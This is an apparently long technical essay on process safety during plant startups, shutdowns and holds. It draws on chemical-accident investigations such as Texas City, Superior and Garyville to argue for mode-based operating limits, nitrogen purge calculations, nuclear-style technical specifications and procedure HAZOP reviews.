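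A simpler accident happened at Marathon's refinery in Garyville, Louisiana, on 21 February 2022, while the crew was restarting a hydrocracker after a turnaround. CSB reported on it in February 2026. The crew sent nitrogen through the equipment to drive out air that had entered during maintenance. Some of the nitrogen passed through a vacuum ejector, a device with no moving parts that uses a fast jet of steam or another fluid to create suction. The ejector wasn't operating and was only part of the nitrogen's path.

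When the purge was complete, an operator closed one of the ejector's valves but left open the one between the ejector and the high-pressure process. The crew then started the flow of hydrogen and hydrocarbons, and the pressure in the unit rose. The pressure in the ejector reached about 1,465 psi, four times its design pressure of 360 psi, and the ejector ruptured at 9:22 a.m. The resulting fire burned for three hours and caused about $54 million in damage.

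In this case the pressure far exceeded a fixed limit, but that limit of 360 psi applied to the ejector. The hydrocracker's other equipment has to withstand much higher pressure. The limit mattered during the restart only because of the open valve. A pressure reading elsewhere in the unit could have been normal for that stage of a startup.

Marathon found that its startup procedure did not include the steps needed to protect the ejector after the purge, and its hazard analysis had not identified the danger. The missing rule is easy to write: before hydrogen enters, confirm that the valve between the ejector and the process is closed. If it was a hand valve with no position signal to the control room, software could not have checked this, and an operator would have had to go and look. CSB suggests that a solid plate at that valve would have given stronger protection, and that removing the ejector,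 which Marathon no longer used, would have been better still.

### Cracking units at Torrance and Superior

A fluid catalytic cracking unit breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. It circulates a fine powder, the catalyst, between two large vessels. In the reactor, the hot catalyst breaks up the oil and becomes coated with carbon, which air then burns off in the regenerator. Pipes wide enough to carry tonnes of powder therefore connect a vessel containing hydrocarbons to one containing air.

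In normal running, the catalyst in the connecting pipes helps to keep the gases apart. During a shutdown, circulation stops and the catalyst can drain away or settle elsewhere. Crews then need some other barrier, and a common one is steam. If steam keeps the reactor at a higher pressure than both the regenerator and the main column downstream, it flows outwards in both directions and separates the air from the hydrocarbons. In symbols, the crew has to maintain

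$$P_{\text{reactor}} > P_{\text{regenerator}} \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{reactor}} > P_{\text{column}}.$$

On 26 April 2018, Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, was shutting down its cracking unit for a turnaround, with 800 to 900 people on site. CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) traces the explosion to air that flowed from the regenerator into the reactor and on through the unit. At 9:58 a.m., two vessels in the gas recovery section exploded. More than 100 metal fragments flew up to 1,200 feet, and one punctured an asphalt tank. Around 17,000 barrels of hot asphalt spread across the refinery and caught fire about two hours later. Thirty-six workers sought medical attention, and the city evacuated 2,507 residents.

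CSB lists the missing safeguards for transient operation first among the safety issues. It contrasts the actual flows with those that UOP, the unit's designer, recommended. It also discusses the steam barrier, the instruments the refinery lacked for monitoring it, and the practice of continually purging the main column with gas. Lead investigator Melike Yersiz also told Wisconsin Public Radio that key safeguards were missing during the shutdown.

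The rule has to compare the pressures with one another, because separate upper and lower limits cannot express the two inequalities. Suppose that each of the three pressures may lie anywhere between 5 and 35 psi (illustrative figures). With the reactor at 15 psi and the regenerator at 18 psi, both are well within their limits, yet air can flow into the reactor. The rule would also have to cover the catalyst, since CSB shows that the instruments might not detect some catalyst levels in the reactor and regenerator during a shutdown.

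The Superior refinery could have known about this hazard. Three years earlier, in 2015, a cracking unit at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had exploded while the crew was keeping it in a hold state. CSB shows side by side the flows that caused the two explosions. Jasi's *CSB identifies six key safety issues that led to 2018 Superior refinery* reports that CSB had released its investigation of the Torrance accident less than a year before the Superior explosion. Chemical Processing's *CSB* (2023), a news report on the Husky investigation, notes that staff at Superior did not know about guidance issued after the Torrance accident.

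Torrance matters here mainly because the unit was in a hold state, which is supposed to be safe to wait in. A held cracking unit can still contain hydrocarbons and air, and its barriers may depend on a steam supply or catalyst bed that can fail during the wait. Holding is therefore not a safe answer to every problem, though engineers writing a specification might be tempted to treat it as one. A rule for the hold should require continued checks of the pressure differences and the catalyst, and set a time by which the crew must either resume operation or complete the shutdown. It should also prevent maintenance from disturbing any barrier that the hold relies on.

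### Six kinds of failure

Sorting the seven sequences by what a rule would have had to check gives six kinds of failure.

1. A step out of order. At Texas City, the written procedure established a flow to storage before heating the column. The crew lit the furnace with the outlet closed.
2. A missing precondition. Garyville admitted hydrogen without isolating the ejector, and Institute restarted without testing its new controls.
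3. A limit valid in one mode but not another. The ejector could safely stay connected during a nitrogen purge, but not at the pressure of the running unit. A temperature suitable for distilling a liquid may be unsuitable for storing it.
4. Material, heat or time building up unseen. Waste collected in the Augusta tank, and the Pascagoula column absorbed heat for five weeks.
5. A change made too fast. Texas City's procedure allowed the crew to heat the liquid returning from the furnace by no more than 50 °F an hour. From 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. it warmed by 73 °F an hour.
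6. An instrument blind outside its normal range. The Texas City level instrument could not register anything above 9 feet.

The first two kinds are easily confused. A step is out of order if the crew does everything required but in the wrong sequence. A precondition is missing if nobody establishes it, so reordering the steps would not help. The two need different rules because checking the order of steps requires a record of what has already happened, while checking a precondition may require only the present state.

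The fifth kind has the weakest support. Only Texas City provides a measured rate. Heating helped push the liquid over the top there, but most of the 19 startups on record for that unit heated the column even faster, at more than 100 °F an hour, and six exceeded 150 °F an hour. None of the earlier ones ended in an explosion, so fast heating may have been dangerous mainly because the column was already full. A rule about the rate alone would have halted most startups on that unit, perhaps with good reason, but the accident doesn't prove that the 50 °F limit was right.

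Texas City shows all six kinds, but this should be read with some caution because CSB's report on it is far more detailed than a four-page digest can be about Augusta or Institute. A fuller account of those two accidents might well add to their entries. The list could also be biased towards failures that happen to distillation columns.

Recent incidents outside the seven provide a modest check on these findings. The CSB reports that at a SABIC plastics plant in Indiana in December 2023, a crew began warming a reactor's outlet pipe at 3:16 a.m., before startup. Material from the last shutdown was still inside, and an open nozzle let in air. The procedure required a flow of nitrogen, but the crew had omitted it because of a change to a leak test. An unstable peroxide formed and exploded at 3:38 p.m. The accident combined a missing precondition, the nitrogen flow, with twelve hours of unseen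 build-up. As at Pascagoula, people had assumed that leftover material was harmless once it had cooled.

At a Formosa plant in Louisiana in October 2024, workers wrapped a steam hose around an ammonia cylinder and turned on the steam while the cylinder's valve was still closed. The cylinder exploded and seriously injured four people. Opening the valve first would have let the ammonia out, so this looks like a step done out of order, although the cylinder also had no relief device.

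In 2020, according to CSB, a crew preparing a unit for startup at PBF Energy's refinery in Delaware City had opened six valves to the atmosphere so that nitrogen could sweep out the air. A board operator then opened a control valve to start the nitrogen, but that valve supplied mostly butane, and a fire broke out within five minutes. The operator took a reasonable action on the wrong valve, a mistake that the six kinds do not include. A precondition that no hydrocarbon supply may be open while the unit is open to the air would still have prevented the fire, whether the cause was a bad instruction, a wrong label or a slip.

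### The objection from fatigue and broken instruments

Many people familiar with these accidents would object that missing specifications had little to do with them. They would blame exhausted crews, neglected maintenance and broken instruments, and argue that a company that ignores its existing rules will ignore new ones too.

Texas City supports this view best. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. He was also running two other units, and by BP's assessment, running all three in steady conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. His experienced supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. because of a family emergency, and BP did not replace him. Operators had reported before the startup that the level instrument needed repair. The sight glass, meant for viewing the liquid directly, had been too dirty to read for years. Because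 there was no time, a supervisor stopped technicians who were checking the alarms, then initialled the procedure to show that the checks were complete. CSB (2005) stated in its preliminary findings that the column should not have been started up.

The missing level limit was only part of the explanation for the unsafe startup. CSB's final report lists nine underlying conditions that contributed to it, including staffing, fatigue, training and faulty instruments. The failure to establish effective safe operating limits is listed last.

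BP's policies already required a formal safety review before a startup of this kind and experienced supervision throughout. The procedure specified a level and a heating rate. But managers let operators mark any step "not applicable" and carry on, so adding another paragraph to the procedure would probably not have helped.

A rule that the control system enforces is harder to get around than one that relies on a supervisor's initials. If the system had kept the feed valve shut until the alarm tests returned a result, initials would not have opened it. Someone in a hurry could have asked for a bypass, but that takes a deliberate decision and leaves a record. The system could also enforce a rule that stops the feed when nothing is leaving the column. The CSB believes that tiredness probably led the operators to fixate on the pressure and overlook its cause. It also quotes the process-safety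 engineer Trevor Kletz, who thought that blaming accidents on human failing was "like saying falls are due to gravity". Software can compare the flows into and out of the column continuously, however long the crew has been at work, so the feed rule is more valuable when operators are tired.

Such a rule might also have stopped many of the earlier startups, delaying a refinery that had been starting this unit nearly four times a year. Those delays could have forced BP to deal with the swings in level, but they could equally have led people to disable the rule.

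All 15 people who died were in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum, and none was involved in the startup. The safety review that BP skipped required a signature confirming that nonessential staff had left the area. No process instrument measures that condition, so even a perfect set of rules for valves and readings would have left it out. It was the precondition with the greatest bearing on the deaths, and a specification for startups should include it.

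The objection applies in part to Pascagoula and Institute. Better valves would have kept steam out of the idle column at Pascagoula, but a temperature and time limit for standby would have worked even with the leaking valves. At Institute, Bayer neglected the ordinary duties of calibration and training, and a test requirement would have exposed this before the restart.

It fits Augusta, Superior and Garyville much less well. Nobody at Augusta had an adequate description of what the catch tank could take. At Garyville, the ejector held until the pressure was four times what its designers had intended, and the procedure lacked the step that would have protected it. The staff at Superior lacked expertise and training, but the missing rules would have covered most of what they needed to know, namely which pressure had to be highest and what would keep air out of the reactor. Torrance is harder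 to classify because worn equipment and a poorly designed hold could each open a path between air and hydrocarbons, and comparing it with Superior does not show which mattered more.

### What fixed limits would have caught

Several answers in the table's last column are judgements, and the one for Torrance is based mostly on that accident's similarity to the one at Superior.

| Accident | Kinds of failure | Would a steady-state envelope have caught it? |
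|---|---|---|
| Augusta, 2001: failed startup | Unseen build-up; missing precondition for opening the tank | Probably not. The danger depended on how much waste the tank had received and on a plugged vent |
| Pascagoula, 2002: standby | Unseen build-up; limit valid in another mode | Probably not, because a limit for distillation takes no account of five weeks' storage |
| Texas City, 2005: restart | All six | BP's documented limit would have missed it. A level limit of 72% would have caught it, but would also have flagged most of the safe startups |
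| Institute, 2008: restart | Missing precondition | Perhaps, but only once the reaction was already running away |
| Torrance, 2015: hold | Probably a missing precondition | Probably not, if each pressure was within its own range |
| Superior, 2018: shutdown | Missing precondition; blind instruments | Probably not. Separate limits do not compare the pressures in the reactor and regenerator |
| Garyville, 2022: restart | Missing precondition; limit valid in another mode | Only if it included a pressure reading and a limit for the ejector itself |

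## Dividing the operation into modes and setting limits for each transition

A column needs different limits when it is cold and empty than when it is boiling, so the specification divides the operation into modes. Each mode is a named state of the plant with its own limits and permitted actions. The specification also lists the permitted moves between modes. The first step in writing it is to list the ways the plant can start and stop.

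### Ten kinds of startup and shutdown

*Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations* (Vaughen, 2020) reviews more than 50 incidents and counts ten startup and shutdown modes across normal, abnormal and emergency operations. CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* (2021) describes five kinds of shutdown, each with the startup that follows it, and these pairs probably make up the ten. The last column of the table below is a judgement about what matters most at each restart.

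| Kind of shutdown | How it comes about | What the restart has to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The crew follows the usual steps to an idle state | A known starting point |
| Process unit, for a project | One unit stops for planned work | New or reassembled equipment, with neighbouring units perhaps still running |
| Whole facility, for a project | The site stops together | Steam, nitrogen and other utilities that also have to restart |
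| Unscheduled | Something goes wrong, and the crew stops the unit by the normal steps | A fault that nobody may have found yet |
| Emergency | The crew or an automatic system stops the unit at once | Valves, contents and equipment in an unfamiliar condition |

CCPS leaves out grade changes in a polymer reactor and a refinery's switch from summer to winter operation, because crews practise these changes routinely and usually make them without stopping the plant. The glossary of its parent body, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), includes product transitions, cleaning and maintenance under *Operating Mode*. This broader list suits a controller better, because a grade change can alter the safe limits even if the plant keeps running.

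The guideline also excludes recoveries that have no written procedure. Its example is a batch reactor that received the wrong reactant and now holds a thick material that normal cleaning can't remove, so experts have to work out what to do. A specification can likewise permit no transition out of such a state until people have written and reviewed a procedure for it.

### Restarting after an emergency shutdown

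Every startup procedure is written for a particular starting state, and an emergency shutdown may leave the plant in a different one. CCPS distinguishes emergency shutdowns that end in the normal idle state from those that end in "a different, safe state". A 2020 conference abstract with the same title as Vaughen's paper raises the questions of whether the shutdown damaged the equipment and whether the restart should have its own procedure.

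The illustrative column from the first section holds about 14 cubic metres of liquid when the level is in the middle of the instrument's range. A procedure for a cold, empty column might specify adding 14 cubic metres of feed. After an emergency shutdown the hot liquid is still there, so following that step would raise the level to at least 4 metres, a metre above the top of the instrument's range. If the step were instead to fill until the reading reached 50%, the crew would add nothing, but they would then open the steam at a rate chosen for cold liquid. If the startup override resets at every restart, it also switches off the low-level interlock on a column that is already hot.

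The guidance is less definite than this example suggests. AIChE's *Process Upsets Require Focus* (2024) warns that valve positions and equipment condition may differ after a trip (an automatic shutdown) and after a planned shutdown, but says only that companies "may have" different restart procedures. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 13* lists the two kinds of restart as a single item.

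Crews would rarely use a completely separate procedure, and it could easily go out of date. A reasonable compromise is to write only a separate beginning. The crew establishes what is in the column, where each valve stands, what caused the shutdown and whether it did any damage. They then bring the column to a state that the ordinary procedure covers and continue from there. AIChE notes that people under pressure to restart tend to repeat whatever fixed the problem last time, which is a good reason to make this assessment a condition of restarting.

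### A mode map for the column

A mode map records five things about each mode: the conditions for entering it, the limits while the plant is in it, the conditions for leaving, the longest permitted stay, and where to go if the planned transition fails. A simple map for the column could look like this, again with illustrative numbers:

| Mode | Entry conditions | Limits while there | Exit | Longest stay | If the transition fails |
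|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Empty and cold; feed and steam isolated | Below 40 °C; no flow | Readiness checks complete: go to purging | None, with daily readings | Stay idle |
| Purging | Valve positions and leak test confirmed | Feed and steam closed; below 1.3 bar | Oxygen below 7%: go to filling | 12 hours | Return to idle |
| Filling | Oxygen below 7%; nonessential staff away | Steam closed; contents below 21 m³ | Level 40–60%: go to heating up | 25 minutes | Stop the feed and drain |
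| Heating up | Level at least 40%; route for products confirmed | Level 20–80%; rise below 30 °C an hour; below 2.5 bar | Readings normal for 30 minutes: go to normal running | 8 hours | Hot hold |
| Normal running | Readings normal for 30 minutes | The steady-state limits | Planned stop: go to draining and cooling | Until the next turnaround | Hot hold |
| Hot hold | Feed closed; level 30–70% | Level 30–70%; below 160 °C and 2.5 bar | Fault resolved: go to heating up | 24 hours | Drain and cool |
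| Tripped | Automatic from any mode except idle | Feed and steam closed; temperature not rising | Assessment complete: go to hot hold or draining | 4 hours | Drain and cool |
| Draining and cooling | Steam closed; room in the receiving tank | Above 1.0 bar; fall below 30 °C an hour | Empty, cold and safe to admit air: go to idle | 12 hours | Stay under nitrogen and call an engineer |

Eight modes make 56 possible moves from one mode to another. This map permits 20 of them and forbids the other 36. For example, the column can't go from tripped straight to heating up, or from idle straight to filling, because the latter would skip the purge.

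Some entry conditions come from general practice. AIChE's *Introduction to Operational Readiness* recommends checking the equipment line-up, leak tightness, isolation and cleanliness before every startup, even after a short stop with no changes. This goes further than OSHA's pre-startup review. Moving nonessential staff away is on the list because of Texas City.

The maximum time allowed in a mode should be based on how long the step is expected to take. Warming the column from 20 to 150 °C at 30 °C an hour takes 4 hours and 20 minutes, so a column still heating after 8 hours probably has a fault. Filling is limited to 25 minutes because after that the liquid is above the level instrument's range.

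For each way a transition can fail, a designer should check that the plant would meet the entry conditions of the planned fallback. *Controlling Human Performance Between Both Unplanned and Planned Tasks* lists shutdown, "safe park" (a kind of hold state) and emergency shutdown as written responses when a crew cannot correct a deviation in time. But a hold is not always available. If heating fails because the level has dropped to 15%, the column does not meet the hot hold's requirement of at least 30% and has to trip instead. The last fallback must be a state where the plant can stay for as long as necessary.

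### Limits on rate, pressure, contents and time

The simplest change is to let each bound depend on the mode. If $m$ is the current mode, each reading $x_i$ must satisfy

$$l_i(m) \le x_i \le u_i(m).$$

An idle, empty column then violates no limits. However, each of these limits still applies to a single reading at a single moment, and transitions need several other kinds of limit.

A limit on the heating or cooling rate needs to state the period over which the rate is measured. If the limit is 30 °C an hour and the monitor compares each reading with the one an hour earlier, the temperature could jump 30 °C in a minute without breaking the limit, provided it then stayed flat. Comparing readings a minute apart would catch the jump, but a half-degree flicker would also count as 30 °C an hour. Allowing 5 °C in any ten minutes might be a sensible compromise, though the right period depends on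 the metal and the instrument.

Steel vessels often need a limit that combines pressure and temperature. Many steels are brittle when cold, so a pressure that is harmless in a hot vessel can crack a cold one. Engineers draw a curve giving the highest pressure allowed at each temperature. For one vessel, the curve might allow 5 bar below 40 °C, rising in a straight line to 20 bar at 90 °C. A pressure of 15 bar would then be acceptable at 90 °C but dangerous at 30 °C. The crew has to warm this vessel before raising the pressure during startup, and lower the pressure before cooling it during shutdown.

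Nuclear plants have formal limits of this type. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides for a reactor-specific document that sets the vessel's pressure and temperature limits, including heating and cooling rates. The limits apply for a stated period of neutron exposure, because radiation gradually makes the steel more brittle. Chemical plants should also expect their limits to change, since some steels become brittle after years at high temperature.

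An inventory limit applies to the calculated contents of a vessel. In the column's case this is

$$V(t) = V(0) + \int_0^t (F - B - D)\,ds,$$

where $F$ is the feed and $B$ and $D$ are the flows out. A limit of 21 cubic metres would stop the filling even if the level instrument failed. The calculation does not stay accurate indefinitely. A 2% error in a feed of 50 cubic metres an hour adds up to about 0.4 cubic metres in 25 minutes but 24 cubic metres in a day, more than the whole limit. The controller therefore needs to correct the total regularly against a level reading that it has good reason to trust.

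Standby limits should account for both temperature and time. As a rough rule, many reactions double in speed with every 10 °C. If tests showed that the liquid in the column could safely wait 24 hours at 160 °C, the limit could be

$$\int 2^{(T(t)-160)/10}\,dt \le 24 \text{ hours}.$$

At a steady 140 °C this would allow 96 hours. The formula is unsafe for a material whose decomposition accelerates as unstable products accumulate or as the reaction generates heat faster than the vessel loses it. Tests of such a material have to cover the full waiting time, and the crew should empty the vessel well before the tested time runs out.

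### Purging a vessel of methane

Some transitions are dangerous even though the starting and final states are both safe. A closed vessel full of methane cannot burn inside because it contains no oxygen, and one full of air has no fuel. But if a crew replaces the methane by blowing in air, the mixture in the vessel becomes flammable partway through.

Crowl (2012) gives the flammable range of methane in air as 5% to 15% by volume. If air is blown into a vessel full of methane and mixes perfectly, the methane falls to 15% after 1.9 vessel volumes of air have entered and to 5% after 3.0, so the contents stay flammable for 1.1 volume changes. Under the same assumption, methane blown into a vessel full of air passes through the range faster, in about 0.11 volume changes, but a single spark in that time can still ignite the mixture.

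The solution is to use nitrogen in between, and a composition diagram shows how much. The diagram is a triangle with pure methane, pure oxygen and pure nitrogen at its corners. Every mixture of the three is a point in the triangle, and air is on the side between oxygen and nitrogen, at 21% oxygen. Mixing two gases moves the composition along the straight line between their points. The flammable mixtures of methane, air and added nitrogen form a wedge. Its wide end lies on the line from methane to air, between 5% and 15% methane, and it narrows as nitrogen increases. The tip is at about 12% oxygen, which Crowl gives as methane's limiting oxygen concentration, the level below which no mixture burns.

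Adding nitrogen to the methane moves the composition along the triangle's zero-oxygen side. Admitting air later moves it in a straight line towards the air point. The purge has gone far enough when that line passes below the flammable wedge.

The usual estimate places the tip where there is exactly enough oxygen to burn the fuel. If $L$ is the limiting oxygen concentration in percent, and one molecule of fuel needs $z$ molecules of oxygen, the fuel concentration at the tip is $L/z$. A line from air through that point reaches zero oxygen at a fuel concentration of

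$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{L}{z(1 - L/21)} = \frac{12}{2(1 - 12/21)} = 14\%.$$

The crew should therefore bring methane below about 14% before admitting air. A measured flammability diagram gives nearly the same limit. The tip of its flammable region is near 6% methane, 36% nitrogen and 58% air, and a line from pure air through that point reaches zero air at 14.3% methane.

Stopping the nitrogen purge too early is dangerous. A mixture of 20% methane and 80% nitrogen can't burn, but if air is then let in until it makes up 70% of the contents, the vessel holds 6% methane and 14.7% oxygen, which can burn. A monitor that checked only whether the present mixture was flammable would allow the crew to open the air valve. The specification therefore needs a permissive that keeps the valve closed until the methane concentration is low enough.

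For the amount of nitrogen, let $n$ be the number of vessel volumes that have entered. With perfect mixing, the methane concentration is

$$C = C_0 e^{-n}.$$

Diluting pure methane to 14% with nitrogen takes $n = \ln(100/14) = 1.97$ volume changes. A vessel the size of the column, about 212 cubic metres, therefore needs about 420 cubic metres of nitrogen. This only reaches the boundary, and adding a margin by going a fifth lower, to about 11%, takes 2.2 volume changes.

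Other fuels need more nitrogen. Michigan Tech's *Ethane* and *Propane* give 7% and 6.2% as the fuel concentrations to reach before admitting air, which for propane takes 2.8 volume changes. With the oxygen limits from the same diagrams, the formula gives 6.9% for ethane, which is close, and 5.2% for propane, which is somewhat cautious.

Purging air from a vessel before filling it with methane takes less nitrogen, because oxygen has to fall only from 21% to below the limiting oxygen concentration of 12%. This takes 0.56 volume changes. Operators commonly leave a margin by purging to 60% of that limit, or about 7%, the figure in the mode map, which takes 1.1 volume changes.

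Real vessels also have corners and side pipes that nitrogen may barely reach. Counting volume changes is a good way to plan the purge, but measured samples from several points are a better exit condition. The crew has to choose the analyser carefully, because some combustible-gas detectors need oxygen to work and can give false readings in nitrogen.

### Numbered modes in nuclear reactors

For decades, nuclear plants have used rules that depend on the operating mode. The NRC's standard technical specifications for Westinghouse reactors, a model for each plant's binding operating rules, define six modes. In the table, $k_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the previous generation.

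| Mode | $k_{\text{eff}}$ | Power (% of rated) | Average coolant temperature (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power operation | At least 0.99 | Above 5 | Any |
| 2. Startup | At least 0.99 | 5 or less | Any |
| 3. Hot standby | Below 0.99 | – | 350 or more |
| 4. Hot shutdown | Below 0.99 | – | Between 200 and 350 |
| 5. Cold shutdown | Below 0.99 | – | 200 or less |
| 6. Refuelling | – | – | – |

Refuelling begins when at least one bolt on the vessel head is less than fully tightened. The modes therefore depend on the physical state of the reactor, whatever the crew intends to do next. (The two temperature boundaries are standard values that a plant can replace with its own.)

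Each operating limit applies in specified modes. The limit on the difference between the core's measured and predicted reactivity, for example, applies only in Modes 1 and 2. The required response can also depend on the mode. Coolant pressure must not exceed 2,735 psi in Modes 1 to 5. If it exceeds this limit in Mode 1 or 2, the operators have an hour to correct it and reach hot standby. In Modes 3 to 5 they have five minutes to correct it, probably because the vessel may be colder and more brittle.

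If the operators cannot meet a limit or carry out its prescribed remedy, they must begin to act within an hour, then reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. An earlier version of this timetable, in a 1980 NRC letter, had the same 37-hour total but allowed only one hour to reach hot standby.

Before entering a mode, operators must have completed the required tests on time and must meet the limits that apply in that mode. This rule would have barred Bayer from restarting its chemical plant at Institute with untested controls. If a system is out of service, operators can enter the mode only if the rules already allow unlimited operation in that condition, a risk assessment finds the change acceptable, or the specific limit allows it. These restrictions never prevent a mode change that is part of a shutdown.

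In its proposal TSTF-359, the industry's Technical Specifications Task Force considers the exception for risk assessments generally acceptable for systems whose loss is at least as risky in the lower modes as at full power. The reason is that starting up without such a system does not increase the risk from its absence. A few especially important systems typically do not get the exception. NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specification Improvement* (2003) offered plants a standard way to apply for changes to their limits on changing mode.

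The coldest state is not always the best fallback. The NRC considered a change that would let plants stay in hot shutdown for short repairs, typically two or three days and at most a week, provided they assessed and managed the risk. Shutdown states have their own hazards. For example, NRC training material describes one set of accident analyses in which the containment building is open at the start of low-power and shutdown accidents but isolated at the start of full-power ones.

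Nuclear practice shows that a plant can run under a detailed specification based on modes, but not how many accidents this prevents. Such a specification would also need changes for a chemical plant. Allowing an hour to begin acting is far too long for a column that can fill above the range of its level instrument in 25 minutes, and process plants vary much more in design and chemistry than one manufacturer's reactors do.

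### Alarms that change with the mode

In state-based alarming, the current mode determines which alarms are active and at what settings. An idle column no longer sets off four alarms for being cold and empty, and an alarm for missing outlet flow can be active only when product should be leaving. *Addressing Modes of Operation in Process Hazard Analysis (PHA)*, by Primatech, a consultancy that sells hazard-analysis training and software, gives a similar example in which a high-level alarm matters while a tank is filling but not during a transfer.

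These alarms are only as reliable as the mode signal. If the system wrongly classes a hot column as idle, it silences the alarms that would reveal the mistake. It is therefore sensible to keep a few alarms active in every mode, including those for high pressure and unexpected temperature rises, and to manage changes to interlocks separately.

### How many modes, and which one the plant is in

With too few modes, the limits again become too wide. For example, a single "startup" mode covering both filling and heating would allow steam into an empty column. If an action, such as opening the steam valve, is safe in one part of a mode but dangerous in another, the mode needs dividing or the action needs a permissive.

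Having too many modes causes a different problem, because someone has to permit or forbid every possible move between them, and twenty modes have 380. There can also be gaps between modes. If filling ends when the level reaches 40% but heating requires 45%, a column at 42% has finished one mode and cannot enter the next. The NRC's temperature boundaries leave no gaps, since hot standby applies at 350 °F and above, hot shutdown between 350 °F and 200 °F, and cold shutdown at 200 °F and below. Process readings fluctuate more, so a plant may also need to require a reading to stay past a boundary for several minutes before the mode changes.

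Three linked units with eight modes each have 512 combinations of modes, far too many for separate sets of limits. AIChE's *Key Principles for Operating Procedures* recommends considering what information other units need during a startup or shutdown. A map can include this as entry conditions that refer to the neighbouring unit. The column may start heating, for example, only if the unit that takes its product is ready to receive it.

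Even well-chosen modes and limits fail if the controller misjudges which mode the plant is in. The controller can follow the procedure and assume that each completed step had its intended effect, but this goes wrong if a valve sticks or someone operates it by hand. It can also infer the mode from measurements, though these can be much the same during a hot hold and the last hour of heating up. It is safer to use both methods and treat a disagreement between them as a fault.

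While the mode is uncertain, the controller can obey the limits of every mode that the evidence still allows. If $M$ is the set of possible modes and $E_m$ is the set of safe conditions in mode $m$, the plant must stay within

$$\bigcap_{m \in M} E_m.$$

If the column could be either filling or heating up, for instance, the steam valve must stay closed, because steam is not allowed during filling. Sometimes the limits can't all be met. An idle column must be empty, while a running one needs a level of at least 30%, so a controller that can't tell which mode the column is in has no level that satisfies both. The specification must define the response to such conflicts in advance. For this column, the response could be to close the feed and steam, keep the pressure relief available and send someone to find out what the column contains.

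## Finding the hazards in a procedure, step by step

Someone has to find out what can go wrong in each mode before anyone can write limits and permissives for it. The usual tool is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team of engineers and operators applies a standard list of guide words to a design. The chemical company ICI laid the basis for the method in 1963, according to Haugen and Rausand in *Risk Assessment*.

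An ordinary HAZOP works from the plant's drawings. The team divides them into sections and asks what would cause more flow, no flow, reverse flow, high level, low temperature and so on in each one, and what would follow. These questions suit a running plant, where each variable has a steady intended value to deviate from. During a startup, the intended feed might rise from zero at two o'clock to 50 cubic metres an hour at six. The danger may be that the steam came on before the feed, and asking about "more flow" doesn't lead a team to that kind of error.

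The team can also mistakenly rely on safeguards that work only during normal operation. Bridges and Clark report that the HAZOP team for the Texas City unit judged the column's independent high-level switch not to be critical because instruments in neighbouring units would reveal a level problem and an operator would see it on the sight glass during rounds. But conditions in the neighbouring units fluctuate during a startup anyway, and crews routinely filled the column past the switch. With the hindsight of the explosion, Bridges and Clark think a review of the startup steps would probably have shown that the switch was critical and might have led to an interlock on the feed.

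Many companies try to cover transitions by adding a prompt such as "deviations during startup" to the list for each section, but the prompt can become a formality. At Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, the 2006 review team wrote that startup was non-routine work and that existing procedures dealt with it adequately. Four years later, a heat exchanger ruptured during a startup and killed seven people. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017) quotes CSB's criticism of that review and adds that citing a procedure does not analyze what happens when someone makes a mistake in following it.

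They also argue that the US rule already requires more, because companies must analyse the hazards of the process, with no exception for non-routine work. Regulators have sometimes enforced it that way. After a fatal heater explosion during a startup at Ashland Oil's refinery in Catlettsburg, Kentucky, the state regulator cited the company because its hazard analysis covered only normal operation. Ashland had to rewrite its procedures and redo the analyses to include a review of the steps.

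### Single actions and seven guide words

In a procedure HAZOP, the team examines the instructions rather than the piping. It first states the plant's condition at the start of step 1. It then splits every instruction into single actions, since "line up and start the pump" may involve four or five. The team applies the guide words to each action.

The starting condition alone can make a procedure hazardous. At Williams Geismar in 2013, the spare heater had been out of service for 16 months, and people expected it to contain nitrogen. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022), a review of large losses by an engineer at the insurer Swiss Re, explains that propane had entered through a valve that leaked or that someone had opened. Three minutes after hot water began to flow through the heater, the trapped propane expanded and burst it. The plant had no procedure for switching heaters,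 so nobody had been required to record what was inside.

Bridges and Clark use seven guide words and an optional eighth. The examples below apply most of them to one action, opening the illustrative column's steam valve to 20%.

| Guide word | What the team asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | What if nobody does it? | The column stays cold, and light material leaves with the bottom product |
| Part of | What if only some of a combined action happens? | A step says to close three drains, and the operator closes two |
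| More | What if someone does too much, or does it too fast? | The valve goes to 60% and the liquid boils violently |
| Less | What if someone does too little, or does it too slowly? | The column is still heating after eight hours |
| Out of sequence | What if it happens too early? | Steam reaches the heater before liquid covers it |
| As well as | What if something else happens too? | The operator also opens a bypass to save time |
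| Other than | What if someone uses the wrong item or material? | The steam goes to the column next door |
| Missing (optional) | Does the procedure lack a step before this one? | Nobody wrote a step to drain water from the steam line |

For each deviation, the team records causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends changes if the safeguards look too weak. The team can't just list "operator error" as a cause. It has to ask why a competent person would make the error, and might find two identical switches, a badly labelled valve or a step that one person must do while busy with another. Bridges and Clark want two operators in the room, one senior and one junior. In one of their cases, a team had assumed that operators would recognise the sound of fluid rushing backwards through an open drain valve. While going through the steps, the senior operators realised that a newcomer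 might not know the sound was abnormal. The procedure also left out the step for closing the drain.

In a shorter version, the team asks only two questions about each step: what if it is not performed, and what if it is performed wrong? For simple, well-understood tasks, Bridges and Clark ask just once, about the whole procedure, which mistakes could lead to a serious outcome. They use the full set for procedures where a mistake could be catastrophic, and the two questions for tasks with lower stakes or less complexity. They also advise against starting the analysis until the written procedure is at least 80% accurate, because otherwise the team analyses steps that nobody follows.

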